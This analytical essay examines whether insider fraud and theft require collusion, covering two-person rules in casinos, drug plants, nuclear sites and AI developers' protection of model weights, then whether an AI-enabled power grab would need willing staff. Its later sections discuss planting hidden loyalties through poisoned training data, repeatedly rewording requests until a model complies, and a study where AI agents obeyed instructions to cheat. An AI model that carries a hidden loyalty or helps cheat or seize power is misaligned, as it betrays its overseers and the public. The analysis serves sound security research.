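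Seniority could distort the comparison in either direction. If groups tend to include a manager, they should last longer than lone frauds for that reason alone, and equal durations would mean that having partners shortened them. But in the frauds that Cummings and colleagues studied, senior insiders seldom had partners (one of 31, against 12 of the other 36). Frauds in that study lasted an average of 33 months for senior insiders and 18 for the others. If duration depended only on seniority, lone frauds would average about 26 months and collusive ones about 19, counting cases with unknown partners as lone ones. Collusion would therefore appear to shorten a fraud by seven months even if it had no effect. A fair comparison would set lone managers against groups led by managers, and lone employees against groups of employees. ACFE publishes durations by group size and by position, but not by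 both together.

Trends over time don't solve these problems. Between ACFE's 2012 and 2022 editions, the share of frauds with more than one perpetrator rose from 42% to 58%, while the median duration fell from 18 months to 12. This counts against the idea that partners greatly prolong a fraud, but 17 of the 18 anti-fraud controls that ACFE tracks also became more common over the decade, which could have shortened frauds of every size.

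The most serious gap is that the survey leaves out groups nobody has found. Suppose 50 out of 100 groups include a member responsible for checking the others' work, and investigators never catch them but catch the other 50 after about a year. The survey would show a median of 12 months for groups, as it does now, but would miss the groups that matter most to premise 3. Frauds still running when a survey closes are missing for the same reason, and they will tend to be the long ones.

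ACFE could narrow this gap with data it already collects. A group that has recruited the person who checks its work can defeat that check, but it has less protection against being discovered by accident. Suppose groups committed half of the frauds that account reconciliation uncovered, but three-quarters of those discovered by accident. That would be a sign that groups often get past routine checks, and that many more of them remain undiscovered.

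## How rules requiring several people failed or held

The recorded cases contradict premise 4 of the argument, that nothing can substitute for a willing person. Insiders have got past the need for a second person by using an exception code, overriding a check or waiting for colleagues to leave the room. In one bank robbery, outsiders forced two managers to open a vault that neither could open alone. Casinos, drug factories and nuclear sites use stricter versions of the two-person rule that leave fewer such gaps, but the evidence that these versions work comes mostly from the people who run them.

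### Approvers and willing partners

A rule may require several approvals, but an offender needs only as many willing people as the least demanding way of getting the same result requires. That number is harder to work out than the number of approvals, because it depends on every other way of getting that result.

Suppose a firm requires three approvals for a large payment, but only two if the payment is marked as urgent. A dishonest approver can mark the payment as urgent and so needs one partner instead of two, or none if he can trick a colleague into signing. If the finance director can also release any payment alone, a dishonest director needs no partner either.

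Deception can matter far more than dishonesty. Suppose Ben has a 1% chance of knowingly joining Ana's fraud and, if he doesn't join, a 20% chance of approving her false invoice without reading it properly. Her chance of getting his approval is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Replacing Ben with someone who would never steal but is just as careless lowers this only to 20%. If Ben instead halves his error rate by checking more carefully, it falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but vetting approvers for honesty adds little whenever they are much easier to fool than to corrupt.

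### Rings that supplied both approvers

Sometimes the offender finds the partner that the rule requires. One organisation in King's study required two employees to issue tax refund cheques, but both belonged to the same criminal ring and issued false cheques to accomplices outside the organisation. Because of the rule, the ring needed two insiders, but it was able to get them.

This is the clearest example of a pair defeating a two-person rule, but the evidence for it is uncertain. King doesn't name the organisation, and it may be the Washington tax office, whose refund fraud he also describes. If so, his statement that both employees took part goes further than the convictions, which established only one knowing insider in the office.

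Casinos have also lost money to groups of employees. ASIS International's *When the Chips Are Down* (2009) describes three slot-machine technicians at a Las Vegas casino who stole an estimated $1 million or more by generating false jackpots. In another case, police arrested a casino employee in California on suspicion of embezzling over $400,000, and investigators believed that a supervisor in the cash cage, where staff exchange chips for money, had helped him. Neither account makes clear whether a control made the extra people necessary, so these cases don't show that a two-person rule caused the collusion.

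### Approvals without a willing partner

In the following cases, a procedure required a second person or a separate check, but the offence needed fewer willing insiders than one would expect from the procedure.

| Place | What the procedure required | How the offence got past it | Willing insiders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | A caseworker and a supervisor | A caseworker marked the case as expedited | One |
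| Credit-reporting company | Verification of changes to records | An employee with authority to do so overrode it | One with that authority |
| Luch nuclear plant, Russia | Two people present | The thief waited until he was alone | One |
| Northern Bank, Northern Ireland | Two managers to open the vault | Robbers kidnapped the managers' families | None |

*Exceptions.* In the benefits case King describes, two caseworkers spent six months opening false food-stamp cases or raising the payments on existing ones. The recipients handed over part of the money, and the caseworkers made $32,000. This would count as insider collusion in most tallies, even though either caseworker could open an expedited case alone, without a supervisor. The number of people in a ring is therefore a poor guide to how many were needed to get past the control.

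Exceptions to security rules are especially useful to insiders because staff know about them. Bunn and Sagan describe a Russian nuclear institute with two radiation monitors, one American and one Russian, on the way to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays, work in the building next door set off the more sensitive American monitor, so staff turned it off, and an insider who knew this could have planned a theft for that day.

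A car salesman started a credit-reporting fraud ring in which two employees had override authority, so in effect only their approval mattered. The fraud lasted more than a year, until a routine audit found a discrepancy.

*Credentials.* An employee of another credit-reporting agency altered customers' records for money and used co-workers' stolen passwords to hide this. The software developer who collected reward points did so by guessing a colleague's password. As far as the accounts show, neither used a colleague's password to forge a formal approval. When someone does use a stolen password to give an approval, the log leads investigators to an innocent colleague.

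Accounts conflict over whether Edward Snowden, the contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency in 2013, stole colleagues' passwords. The agency told Congress in a 2014 memo that one civilian colleague had entered his own password at Snowden's computer and that Snowden had captured it without the colleague's knowledge. Press reports that he obtained passwords from 20 or more colleagues relied on unnamed sources, and Snowden has denied stealing any. The agency's director said in June 2013 that it would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators, but such a rule wouldn't stop an administrator who could log in as the second person.

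Insiders can also use colleagues who do not know about the scheme. Cummings and colleagues concluded that managers did not need accomplices. The vice president of a credit union, for example, charged personal expenses to a company card and took cash advances against company policy. To justify the advances, he sent false invoices to the departments concerned, and he later used a fake contract to have money wired to his wife's organisation. The account mentions no colleague who knew. Outsiders can use staff in the same way. In one of King's cases, a man who had resigned from a law enforcement agency persuaded former colleagues to look up companies for him, and he and his partners used the results for insider trading.

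The conclusion about managers is plausible, but it may make their staff look more innocent than they were. A subordinate who suspected the truth had good reason to tell investigators that she hadn't, and prosecutors would have found it hard to prove that she was lying.

A two-person rule can fail because the second person is absent. Leonid Smirnov took uranium from the Luch plant while his colleagues were out of the room, and Camp and Williams (2020) list this as a failure of the rule. They also assume that the rule failed at the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, but nobody knows who opened the valve there, so two people may have opened it together.

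*Coercion.* The Northern Bank robbery is the most extreme case, because the robbers needed no willing insider. In 2004 they went to the homes of two managers disguised as policemen, took the managers' families hostage and forced the two men to help them take £26 million from the vault. As Bunn and Sagan point out, no background check can prevent people from acting to protect their families. If the vault had required a third keyholder, the robbery would have been harder because the robbers would have had to take a third family hostage, but they still would not have had to corrupt anyone.

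Coercion may be fairly common in large robberies. Camp and Williams, in *Preliminary Results from a Comparative Analysis of Counterintelligence and Insider Threat Mitigation*, summarise an earlier study of 23 high-value heists in which coerced employees were the most common kind of inside help. The study also found that heists with several insiders were "not uncommon", but it counted insiders who took part unwillingly. Bunn and Sagan similarly count the Northern Bank robbery as an insider conspiracy. Counting coerced employees exaggerates how often insiders agree to work together, but these cases show that a rule requiring several people can fail even when none of them takes part willingly.

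### Two-person rules in casinos, drug factories and nuclear sites

Casinos and makers of controlled drugs expect their staff to steal, or at least to be tempted, so they use two-person rules. Bunn and Glynn (2013), in *Preventing Insider Theft*, asked security managers in both industries how they protect cash, chips and narcotics. The interviews covered only a few facilities, all in the United States, and every interviewee was anonymous. The study describes the rules well but cannot show how much theft they prevent.

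In the casinos, a cashier and a security employee must both agree to enter the cash vault. A security escort accompanies any cash or chips moved between the vault, the cashiers' cages and the gaming tables, and both the person handing them over and the person receiving them sign for the amount. The final count usually pairs a cashier with a member of the state's gaming commission, who doesn't work for the casino. Cameras cover the vault and the count room throughout, and the surveillance staff do not report to the casino's general manager, in case the manager is involved in a theft.

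In one of the thefts, separation of duties worked as intended. Dealers may not exchange chips for cash, except for tips that they receive through a separate system, so a dealer who steals chips needs someone else to cash them. At one casino, a dealer recruited a cocktail waitress. She began to spend an unusual amount of time near one table, which gave investigators something to notice, and the casino eventually discovered that the two were colluding.

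Casinos don't apply rules requiring several people everywhere. Managers told Bunn and Glynn that a cashier could probably take a few hundred dollars a day undetected, and that stopping small thefts would often cost more than it saved. A nuclear site can't tolerate small thefts in the same way, because a thief who takes small amounts of uranium for long enough may end up with a dangerous quantity.

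The drug factories use both a two-person rule and repeated measurement. Two employees open the vault, weigh out the active ingredient and take it to the production line, where workers weigh it again. Small batches make it easier to trace a loss, and a separate quality team tests random pills. If the pair stole some of the ingredient and the remaining pills came out weak, testers who had never met them might notice. But these checks can't reveal the theft of pills the company hasn't recorded. Some manufacturers put around 1,005 pills in a bottle labelled 1,000 to be sure of meeting the contracted weight, and distributors treat the extra pills as a windfall. Someone could steal those five pills without causing a shortage in the accounts.

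In 1995, Bunn saw a two-person rule at the Pantex nuclear weapons plant in Texas that required people from two departments. To open a warhead bunker, staff had to move a block weighing several tons with a special forklift and then undo two locks. Operations staff held the key to one lock and security staff held the key to the other. Bunn and Glynn argue that people from separate departments are less likely to share a grievance or to trust each other enough to collude. The earlier evidence on how groups form supports this, though it does not show that people from separate departments never collude.

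In *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, Bunn (2017) recommends that two or three people be present whenever anyone is near nuclear material or in a vital area of a plant. He also recommends cameras, alarms and records of who had access, because a two-person rule gives no protection if both people are conspiring. He cites a study of major thefts outside the nuclear industry in which cases with several insiders were somewhat more common than cases with one.

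### Weak evidence of an effect

Very little research measures how much theft or fraud a two-person rule prevents. According to FM magazine's *4 strategies for curtailing insider fraud*, ACFE found that organisations with anti-fraud controls had losses up to 54% lower and detected frauds up to 50% faster. These figures cover controls in general and don't isolate the effect of separating duties. "Up to" also means that they describe the largest differences rather than the typical ones. Because the figures compare different organisations, better management may explain part of the gap, as with the figures for hotlines.

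Cummings and colleagues found that frauds by the six accountants in their study lasted 41 months on average, compared with 10 months for the 14 customer service employees. They suggest that the accountants were often the only people ensuring that the organisation followed proper accounting procedures, while customer service work was easier to audit. This is some indirect evidence that people who check their own work can hide a fraud for longer. But six cases are very few, and accountants may simply be better at falsifying records than customer service employees.

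The interviews and these comparisons are compatible with separation of duties having a large effect or a small one. Separation still makes sense where nobody can get round it, because an employee who cannot open a vault alone has to do something more difficult.

### What nuclear regulators plan for

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires power plants and some fuel facilities to defend themselves against a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers they should expect. The current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*, includes outside attackers helped by knowledgeable insiders. The help may be active, such as disabling an alarm, or passive, such as giving information. The text separately lists "an internal threat", but it doesn't specify how many insiders a site must withstand in either case.

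The Nuclear Regulatory Commission deliberately left open how many insiders its rule covers. In 2005 Congress told it to consider attacks in which several employees of a facility help. The commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) explains that it deleted the word "individual" from the provision on inside assistance so that the provision could cover more than one person. The regulation therefore allows the commission to require a defence against several insiders, but the public can't tell whether it does, because the detailed descriptions of attackers are in documents that aren't public.

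Ten years after that change, Bunn wrote that nuclear security in many countries, including the United States, was designed mainly to cope with a single insider. This is consistent with the regulation, which permits planning for several insiders but does not appear to require it. The commission treats police and National Guard troops stationed at a plant as outsiders because they are not part of the plant's workforce. If a guardsman and an employee worked together, the commission would therefore count only one insider.

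The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that advises governments on nuclear security, addresses the problem more openly. Its guide *Preventive and Protective Measures Against Insider Threats* (2020) is for governments and the companies that run nuclear sites or transport nuclear material. The guide defines collusion as cooperation with an outside adversary or another insider, and a separate part covers how to evaluate measures against collusion between insiders. Each government decides how much of the guidance to require.

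### Conditions for an effective rule, and their costs

A two-person rule forces an offender to find a willing partner only if he can't choose, command, deceive or bypass the second person. Organisations can do a lot to prevent these workarounds, but doing so takes more staff and slows work. The figures below for staff and delay are illustrations rather than measurements.

Someone independent should appoint the approvers. A manager who picks a loyal subordinate as the second signatory adds little protection, as shown by the managers in King's study who recruited their own staff. The casinos avoid this by using a member of the gaming commission for their cash counts. A two-hour daily count would take 730 hours of the outsider's time a year, or about 40% of an 1,800-hour full-time job. The count also has to wait whenever the outsider is late.

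Approvers should also answer to different bosses, as the two keyholders at Pantex did, so that a single superior can't put pressure on both. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and sickness. A second department that provides its own keyholder around the clock needs another 4.2. An organisation that opens the vault only at set times needs fewer people, but anyone who needs access has to wait. Bunn and Glynn noticed another drawback of separation in casinos, where surveillance staff who know little about an employee may find it harder to interpret what they see.

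A second signature does little to prevent fraud unless the signer examines what he is signing. The drug factories weigh the ingredient twice, whereas the credit union apparently accepted its vice president's invoices without checking them. If a firm makes 100 payments a day and a proper check takes five minutes, checking them all is a full-time job of more than eight hours a day. Checking one in ten at random takes 50 minutes. Someone who submits 12 false invoices would then have a 72% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.9¹²). But someone who needs only one false approval would have a 10% chance of being checked, so sampling is a poor defence against a single act that does lasting damage.

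No one should be able to override the rule alone, as two members of the credit-reporting ring could. A larger pool of approvers reduces the need for overrides. If each approver is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, two named approvers are both available 81% of the time, and about one request in five has to wait. If the firm trains two more people and accepts approval from any two of the four, at least two are available 99.6% of the time and there is little need for an override. However, this requires extra training and gives an offender more people to approach.

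Someone from outside should audit both the transactions and the rule requiring several people, and the people under audit should not be able to decide what the auditors examine. An audit ended the credit-reporting fraud even though the ring had disabled the normal check. But the manager at the Washington tax office had helped design a new computer system and persuaded her superiors to leave her department out of its auditing process.

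The people being tested shouldn't know exactly what the test will involve. At Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, the company that supplied the guards learned the details of mock attacks in advance. According to Bunn and Sagan, its managers told the guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the attackers would target. The guards received outstanding scores, and $2.2 million in bonuses followed. Unannounced tests disrupt work more than scheduled ones, and outside auditors charge for their time. Most audits also take place after the event, so they can shorten a long-running fraud but can't recover something that has already been taken.

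## Rules at AI developers that require several people

An AI developer can require two people to approve any copy of its model weights, much as a casino requires two people to open its vault. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it has such a rule. But the rule doesn't cover other things an insider could misuse. It would not have stopped the Google engineer who stole AI secrets in 2022 and 2023, because he took documents he could already open for his job.

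### Five powers that a developer could split

The table assumes a developer at which one engineer can exercise each of these powers alone.

| Power | What one person could do alone | What a second approval would add |
|---|---|---|
| Copying model weights | Run the model elsewhere, with no restrictions or monitoring | Someone hears the reason for the copy before it leaves |
| Starting or altering a training run | Give the model a hidden loyalty, which later copies inherit | Someone can inspect the code and data first |
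| Changing a model's instructions | Alter the answers that all users receive, within minutes | Someone reads the new text before it takes effect |
| Running a model without its usual restrictions | Get help with a cyberattack that the public version would refuse | Someone knows who has access, and why |
| Switching off logs | Hide any of the above | Someone knows that the records have stopped |

A hidden loyalty is a trained tendency to serve one person's interests in secret. A model's instructions are text that the developer places ahead of every conversation.

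The value of a second approval depends largely on what the approver can check. New instructions may be a page of plain English, which Ben can read in five minutes. Training data is much harder to check. Suppose Ana hides 1,000 harmful examples among 10 million, and Ben reads 500 at random before he approves the run. He has about a 5% chance of seeing any of them (1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰), and he may not recognise a harmful example if he sees one.

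Approving someone's access is different from approving what they do with it. If Ben lets Ana use an unrestricted model for a week of safety testing, he doesn't see what she types. Someone else would have to read a record of her requests that she can't change or delete. A developer might therefore want to protect its logs first. It could send each entry immediately to a system that another department runs, and raise an alarm if any entries are missing.

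A developer can avoid much of the delay from second approvals by requiring them only for riskier actions, and not for stopping or undoing something. If a model starts giving dangerous answers at night, anyone on duty could restore the last approved instructions, but a second person would have to approve new wording. Anyone could pause a training run, but starting or changing one would take two people. A saboteur could still cause delays, but these would usually do less harm than a stolen or corrupted model.

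Splitting one power among several people may achieve little if one person keeps the others. An engineer who needs approval to copy the weights, but can run the unrestricted model on the company's own computers, may not need a copy. A copy would mainly help someone who was about to leave or expected to lose access. Forethought therefore recommends protecting unrestricted models as well, even against senior executives.

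### RAND's report on model weights

Many recommendations for guarding model weights come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and estimates which kinds of attacker, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states, could carry out each one. It also defines five levels of security. Irregular, a co-author's security company, summarises the report in *Securing AI Model Weights*.

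Several of the steps that RAND said AI developers could take right away to protect model weights apply to insiders, who are only part of the threat. Developers could reduce the number of people authorised to access the weights, set up programmes to detect insider threats, and hire outsiders to simulate attacks.

Reducing the number of authorised people helps more when the developer also has a two-person rule. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorised person would steal the weights with probability 0.01, independently of the others. The table shows the chance that the authorised group includes enough people willing to carry out the theft.

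| People with access | At least one willing | At least two willing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.4% |

Cutting the list from 50 to 10 makes a theft by one person about four times less likely and a theft by two willing people about 20 times less likely. As with the 3-of-5 rule, the real benefit would probably be smaller, because colleagues' decisions are linked.

The two-person rule for computer systems existed before RAND's report. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* describes one version as already widespread at major technology companies, and recommends that AI developers adopt it too. Since RAND's report, Anthropic has said that it requires two people to authorise access to its weights, but it is unclear how much RAND influenced that decision.

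### What developers say they require

Anthropic recommends that nobody have permanent access to the most important systems. An engineer who needs access would have to ask a coworker, give a business reason, and accept a time limit. Anthropic calls this multi-party authorisation, and says that even new AI developers without large resources can set it up.

Suppose Ana needs to work on a server that holds model weights. She asks for four hours of access, and Ben reads her reason and approves the request. If she does this 20 times a year, she has access for 80 hours out of 8,760, or less than 1% of the time. A hacker who steals her password therefore usually can't use it to get into the server. The hacker could ask for access in her name, but would have to give Ben a plausible reason.

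The rule does much less to stop Ana herself. Unless another control stops her, she can wait for a session that Ben approved for an honest purpose and copy the weights then, making him an unwitting helper.

Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it had put two-party authorisation for access to weights into practice, as one of more than 100 security controls. Some of the others could limit what Ana does once Ben has let her in. Staff computers, for example, run only approved programs, which makes it harder to install a copying tool. Anthropic also lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems. If a set of weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes and the limit is 10 megabytes per second, copying it out takes about 28 hours. That is far longer than a four-hour session, and gives security staff time to notice. (These figures are invented.)

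Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at outside attackers who don't work for a state. Its security standard, as revised in May 2025, excluded insiders who had access to systems that process the weights or could request it. A two-person rule would have to stop insiders who can ask a coworker for access. Such people may still find theft difficult, but Anthropic did not promise that its controls would stop them.

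There is less public evidence from other developers. In October 2023, OpenAI wrote that it was investing in safeguards against insider threats and that it did not distribute the weights of its unreleased models outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The statement is old, and OpenAI did not say in it how many people must approve a copy. Because the weights could be shared with Microsoft, an approval rule at OpenAI would protect them only if Microsoft had an equally strict one.

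The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against the engineer Linwei Ding lists measures that Google used to protect its secrets. They included badges, cameras, logs of network activity and software that monitored for data leaving the network. Google also limited sensitive files to employees whose jobs required them. Every employee had to use two-factor authentication, which typically requires a password and a code from a phone but does not require a second person.

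| Developer | What the account describes | Second person required? | Whose account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Two-party authorisation for access to weights | Yes | The company's |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Investment in safeguards against insiders | Not stated | The company's |
| Google, 2022–23 | Access by job, logs and monitoring | None listed | US prosecutors' |

Google may well have had stricter rules for its model weights, which were not part of the case. The pattern that Anthropic calls widespread applies to critical computer systems, so a company could follow it and still let engineers open design documents freely.

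### Testing the rule from outside

An outside auditor could check whether a two-person rule works by submitting requests that no careful coworker should approve. If coworkers approved 30 out of 100 requests with vague or irrelevant reasons, an insider with an equally poor excuse would have roughly a 30% chance of getting access without an accomplice. The test would have to be unannounced, unlike the mock attacks at Y-12.

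Outsiders could also take part in the decisions. An outside evaluator is more independent than the coworker in Anthropic's design, but how much this helps depends on what the evaluator can do. An evaluator whose approval the system requires can prevent a copy of the weights from leaving, while one who reads the logs every Friday may not learn about a copy made on Monday until four days after it left. An evaluator who depends on the chief executive for access may also lose it when it is most needed.

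A board committee could protect the evaluator by taking charge of the appointment and requiring its consent before anyone cuts off the evaluator's access. This would not help much if the chief executive controlled the board.

### Linwei Ding

Ding stole from Google without a known partner inside the company. He worked on software for Google's AI supercomputers, and between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded over 1,000 confidential files to a personal account. The files included trade secrets about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. According to the indictment, he copied material into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

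Google noticed when Ding uploaded more files in December 2023. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the chief executive of a start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before.

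While Ding was in China that December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on three days to make it look as if he was there. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, citing the broadcaster KQED, identifies the colleague as an intern. The intern must have known that the scans were misleading, but no one has shown that the intern colluded in the theft. The indictment doesn't suggest that the intern knew about it, and Ding had uploaded most of the files months earlier.

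Scanning his badge for him could also have exposed him, because Google's systems raised an alarm if an employee's badge was in one place and their account was in use from another. The indictment doesn't say whether the scans set off the alarm.

It is less clear whether Ding had partners outside Google. Within weeks of the first uploads, the head of a Chinese company offered him a job as chief technology officer, and Ding later founded his own company. He sent a chat group at his company a document that mentioned the company's experience with Google's computing platform and included the words "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His associates might have guessed from this that he had brought material from Google, but prosecutors charged only Ding.

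A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not shown that Ding knew his actions would benefit the Chinese government. In September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

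In October the US State Department also imposed sanctions on Ding's company and on MiraclePlus, a Chinese venture firm that the department says provided seed money. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies investing. An investment would not show that the firm knew about the stolen files.

### The engineers charged together

In February 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced charges against Samaneh and Soroor Ghandali, two sisters who had worked at Google, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The three are accused of stealing Google's trade secrets together. If the allegations are true, this is a case of collusion between insiders, and the family tie fits the earlier evidence on how such groups form.

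Prosecutors say that both sisters sent Google files to channels on an outside messaging service, with one channel named after each of the three defendants. Jacobs's *Former Google engineers charged with stealing Tensor chip trade secrets* reports that Samaneh sent more than 300 files and Soroor, an intern, sent 34. Khosravi never worked for Google, but copies allegedly reached his work computer at another technology company. The files concerned the processor in Google's Pixel phones, so the case is only loosely connected to advanced AI models.

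Each sister allegedly sent files that she had obtained through her own job, and nothing in the charges suggests that one needed the other to get past a control. A second person could increase the amount stolen, as in the Coinbase case, but a rule requiring two approvals would have been relevant only if it had covered those files.

The alleged method also shows why documents and weights need different protection. Google detected Samaneh's activity in August 2023 and cut off her access. She and Khosravi then allegedly spent months photographing screens that displayed confidential material from Google and from his employer. Software that blocks uploads can't prevent this, but model weights are far too large to steal by photographing screens. If each photograph captured 5,000 characters, at one byte per character, copying 1,000 gigabytes of weights would take 200 million photographs, or more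 than six years at one per second, day and night.

### The xAI lawsuits

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued OpenAI, accusing it of obtaining trade secrets through former xAI employees, including the engineer Xuechen Li. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take secrets. According to Engadget's *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, xAI can't file the claim again.

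The ruling concerned OpenAI's part in the alleged thefts. It did not establish whether any former employee took anything or whether those accused worked together. Several people who leave for the same rival and take files could have worked together or acted separately for the same reason. xAI had also sued one former employee directly in August 2025.

### What three cases can show

| Case | Insiders | Alleged or possible outside partner | Latest known outcome |
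|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | One | Associates in China, knowledge unproven | Convicted of trade-secret theft, appealing |
| Ghandali sisters, Google | Two, allegedly | Samaneh's husband | Charged in February 2026 |
| Former xAI employees | Several accused, cooperation unknown | OpenAI, a claim that failed in court | Suit against OpenAI dismissed |

These cases are too few to give a useful rate of collusion. If the sisters are guilty and the xAI case involved no cooperation between insiders, one of the three cases involved collusion, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1% to 91%. The rates from the fraud studies, 8% to about 24%, fall well within that range.

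The three cases also became public in similar ways, when a company went to court or to the authorities over secrets it believed had been taken. If an engineer secretly changed a model's training, or used an unrestricted model for his own purposes, there might be no rival or foreign start-up to attract attention, and his employer might dismiss him quietly or never find out. The published accounts of the three cases don't describe any insider who needed a second person's approval, so they don't show how easily an insider could get it.

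## Whether a power grab at an AI developer would need several willing people

If an AI developer enforces its approval rules, a junior engineer who wanted to use its models to seize power would probably need several willing colleagues, but the chief executive might need none. Senior people can replace an approver or give an order that looks lawful, and as AI improves, they could give more of the work to AI systems instead of staff who might refuse. Evidence from past fraud cases supports the point about seniority, while the claim about AI rests on argument and a few experiments.

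### Why power grabs have needed many people

The best case for assuming that a power grab needs other people's cooperation is historical. Anyone trying to take power illegitimately has needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply. When enough of them refused, the attempt became difficult or impossible. Anthropic makes this argument in the constitution for its Claude models, the document that describes how they should behave.

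Someone plotting a power grab at an AI developer would need help from the researchers who train the models, the security staff who guard the weights and the managers who decide which customers get access. These people have different bosses and politics, and most could find another job. Anyone who works out what a request is for can refuse it, warn colleagues, or go to a regulator or a journalist. They would have far more reason to do so than someone who notices a colleague padding his expenses, because they would have to live under whatever government followed.

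A plan that needs many staff to cooperate could fail even if each of them would probably comply. Suppose it requires 20 people to do something they recognise as improper, and each has an 80% chance of complying. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.80²⁰, or about 1%.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the main argument against relying on this protection in a 2025 Forethought report, but they agree that it has worked so far. They argue that mature democracies seldom have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A soldier who thinks everyone else will refuse has little to gain from joining a coup.

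### AI systems in place of accomplices

Premise 4 of the argument for separated duties is that nothing can replace a willing person. Forethought argues that advanced AI could replace one in three ways. It is referring to systems that outperform the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, which it considered far beyond the AI of April 2025.

A leader could replace employees with AI systems that obey only the leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer trains an AI system to replace its senior engineers and to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but management successfully argues that these would harm productivity. The system will carry out instructions that many of the engineers would have refused. If AI systems took over 17 of the 20 tasks in the example above, only three people would still have to cooperate, and the chance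 that all three did would be 0.80³, or about 51%.

Developers use their models to help build later ones, so a model's hidden loyalty to one person could pass to its successors and eventually to a model that a government or army buys. Forethought judged in 2025 that giving a prominent model a hidden loyalty would take so much technical work that someone would probably notice. Once AI systems do that work, fewer people will be in a position to notice. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) judged that current models lacked the abilities needed for the most sophisticated hidden loyalties, in which a model schemes for someone across many situations, but might gain them in the near future. They also considered every available defence underdeveloped.

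A few people could keep exclusive access to the most capable systems, perhaps by arguing that security required it. These systems would do the work of the strategists, lawyers and hackers a plotter would otherwise have to recruit.

Researchers can test how readily AI systems go along with improper orders. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for a human or AI agent that would report a series of die rolls, with a payment of one to six cents depending on the number reported. When the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers rewarded compliance. The AI agents overwhelmingly complied. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the cheating but usually didn't end it.

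This is weak evidence that AI can replace reluctant people. Newer models have overtaken the ones tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), and a model that misreports a die roll for six cents may still refuse to help with a coup.

Power grabs have historically needed the help of many people, who could refuse. Anthropic tries to preserve this check by asking Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands". Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control is one of a few things it should never do.

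If this training works, it could protect better than a human workforce, since every copy of the model would refuse. But the copies are not independent in the way that 20 employees partly are. A request that gets past one copy will probably get past the others, so requiring three copies to approve an action adds little protection over requiring one.

A leader can also try again more safely with a model than with a colleague. Suppose a model refuses an improper request 99 times out of 100, and the leader rewords it and asks 100 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A colleague would remember the earlier requests and might report them. A model normally starts each conversation afresh, so the earlier attempts put the leader at risk only if someone else can read the logs. Anthropic's absolute rules forbid Claude to take part in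 a power grab but do not require it to stop or report one. Forethought suggests that AI systems should also alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup.

The table gives a rough judgement of which tasks an AI system could take over and whose consent a plotter might still need. It is based partly on Forethought's scenarios.

| Task | Could AI replace the accomplice? | Whose consent could still block it |
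|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing training code | Largely, once AI research is automated | Reviewers from another team |
| Reviewing that code | Yes, though a copy of the same model is not an independent check | Reviewers whom the leader did not choose |
| Strategy and legal advice | Yes | Nobody's |
| Copying the weights | It could do the technical work | Keyholders, if the system enforces their approval |
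| Getting the model into government use | It could prepare the product and the bid | Officials who test and buy it |
| Using armed force | Only where machines have replaced soldiers | Soldiers and officers, while they are still needed |

The developer's staff could lose their power to refuse to help with a power grab well before soldiers and officials do. But controlling a developer may be of limited use to a plotter until governments or armies rely on its models, and until then people outside the company can still refuse.

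### Orders that look lawful

A leader may not need AI to get around staff who would refuse to help, because most of them need never learn the plan. Suppose a chief executive asks one team to keep fewer records, since old records create legal risk. He asks another team for unrestricted access to a model because approvals slow him down. He asks a third to shorten a review because a rival is about to release a product. An honest chief executive might make all these requests. Banerjee and Aarne point out that senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews.

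In the example with 20 people, each had a 20% chance of refusing a request they recognised as improper. If the requests look routine and that chance falls to 2%, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. That is higher than the 51% for a leader who has automated 17 of the tasks but asks the other three people openly. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that separating duties could even help a leader disguise a plan, because each person sees less of it.

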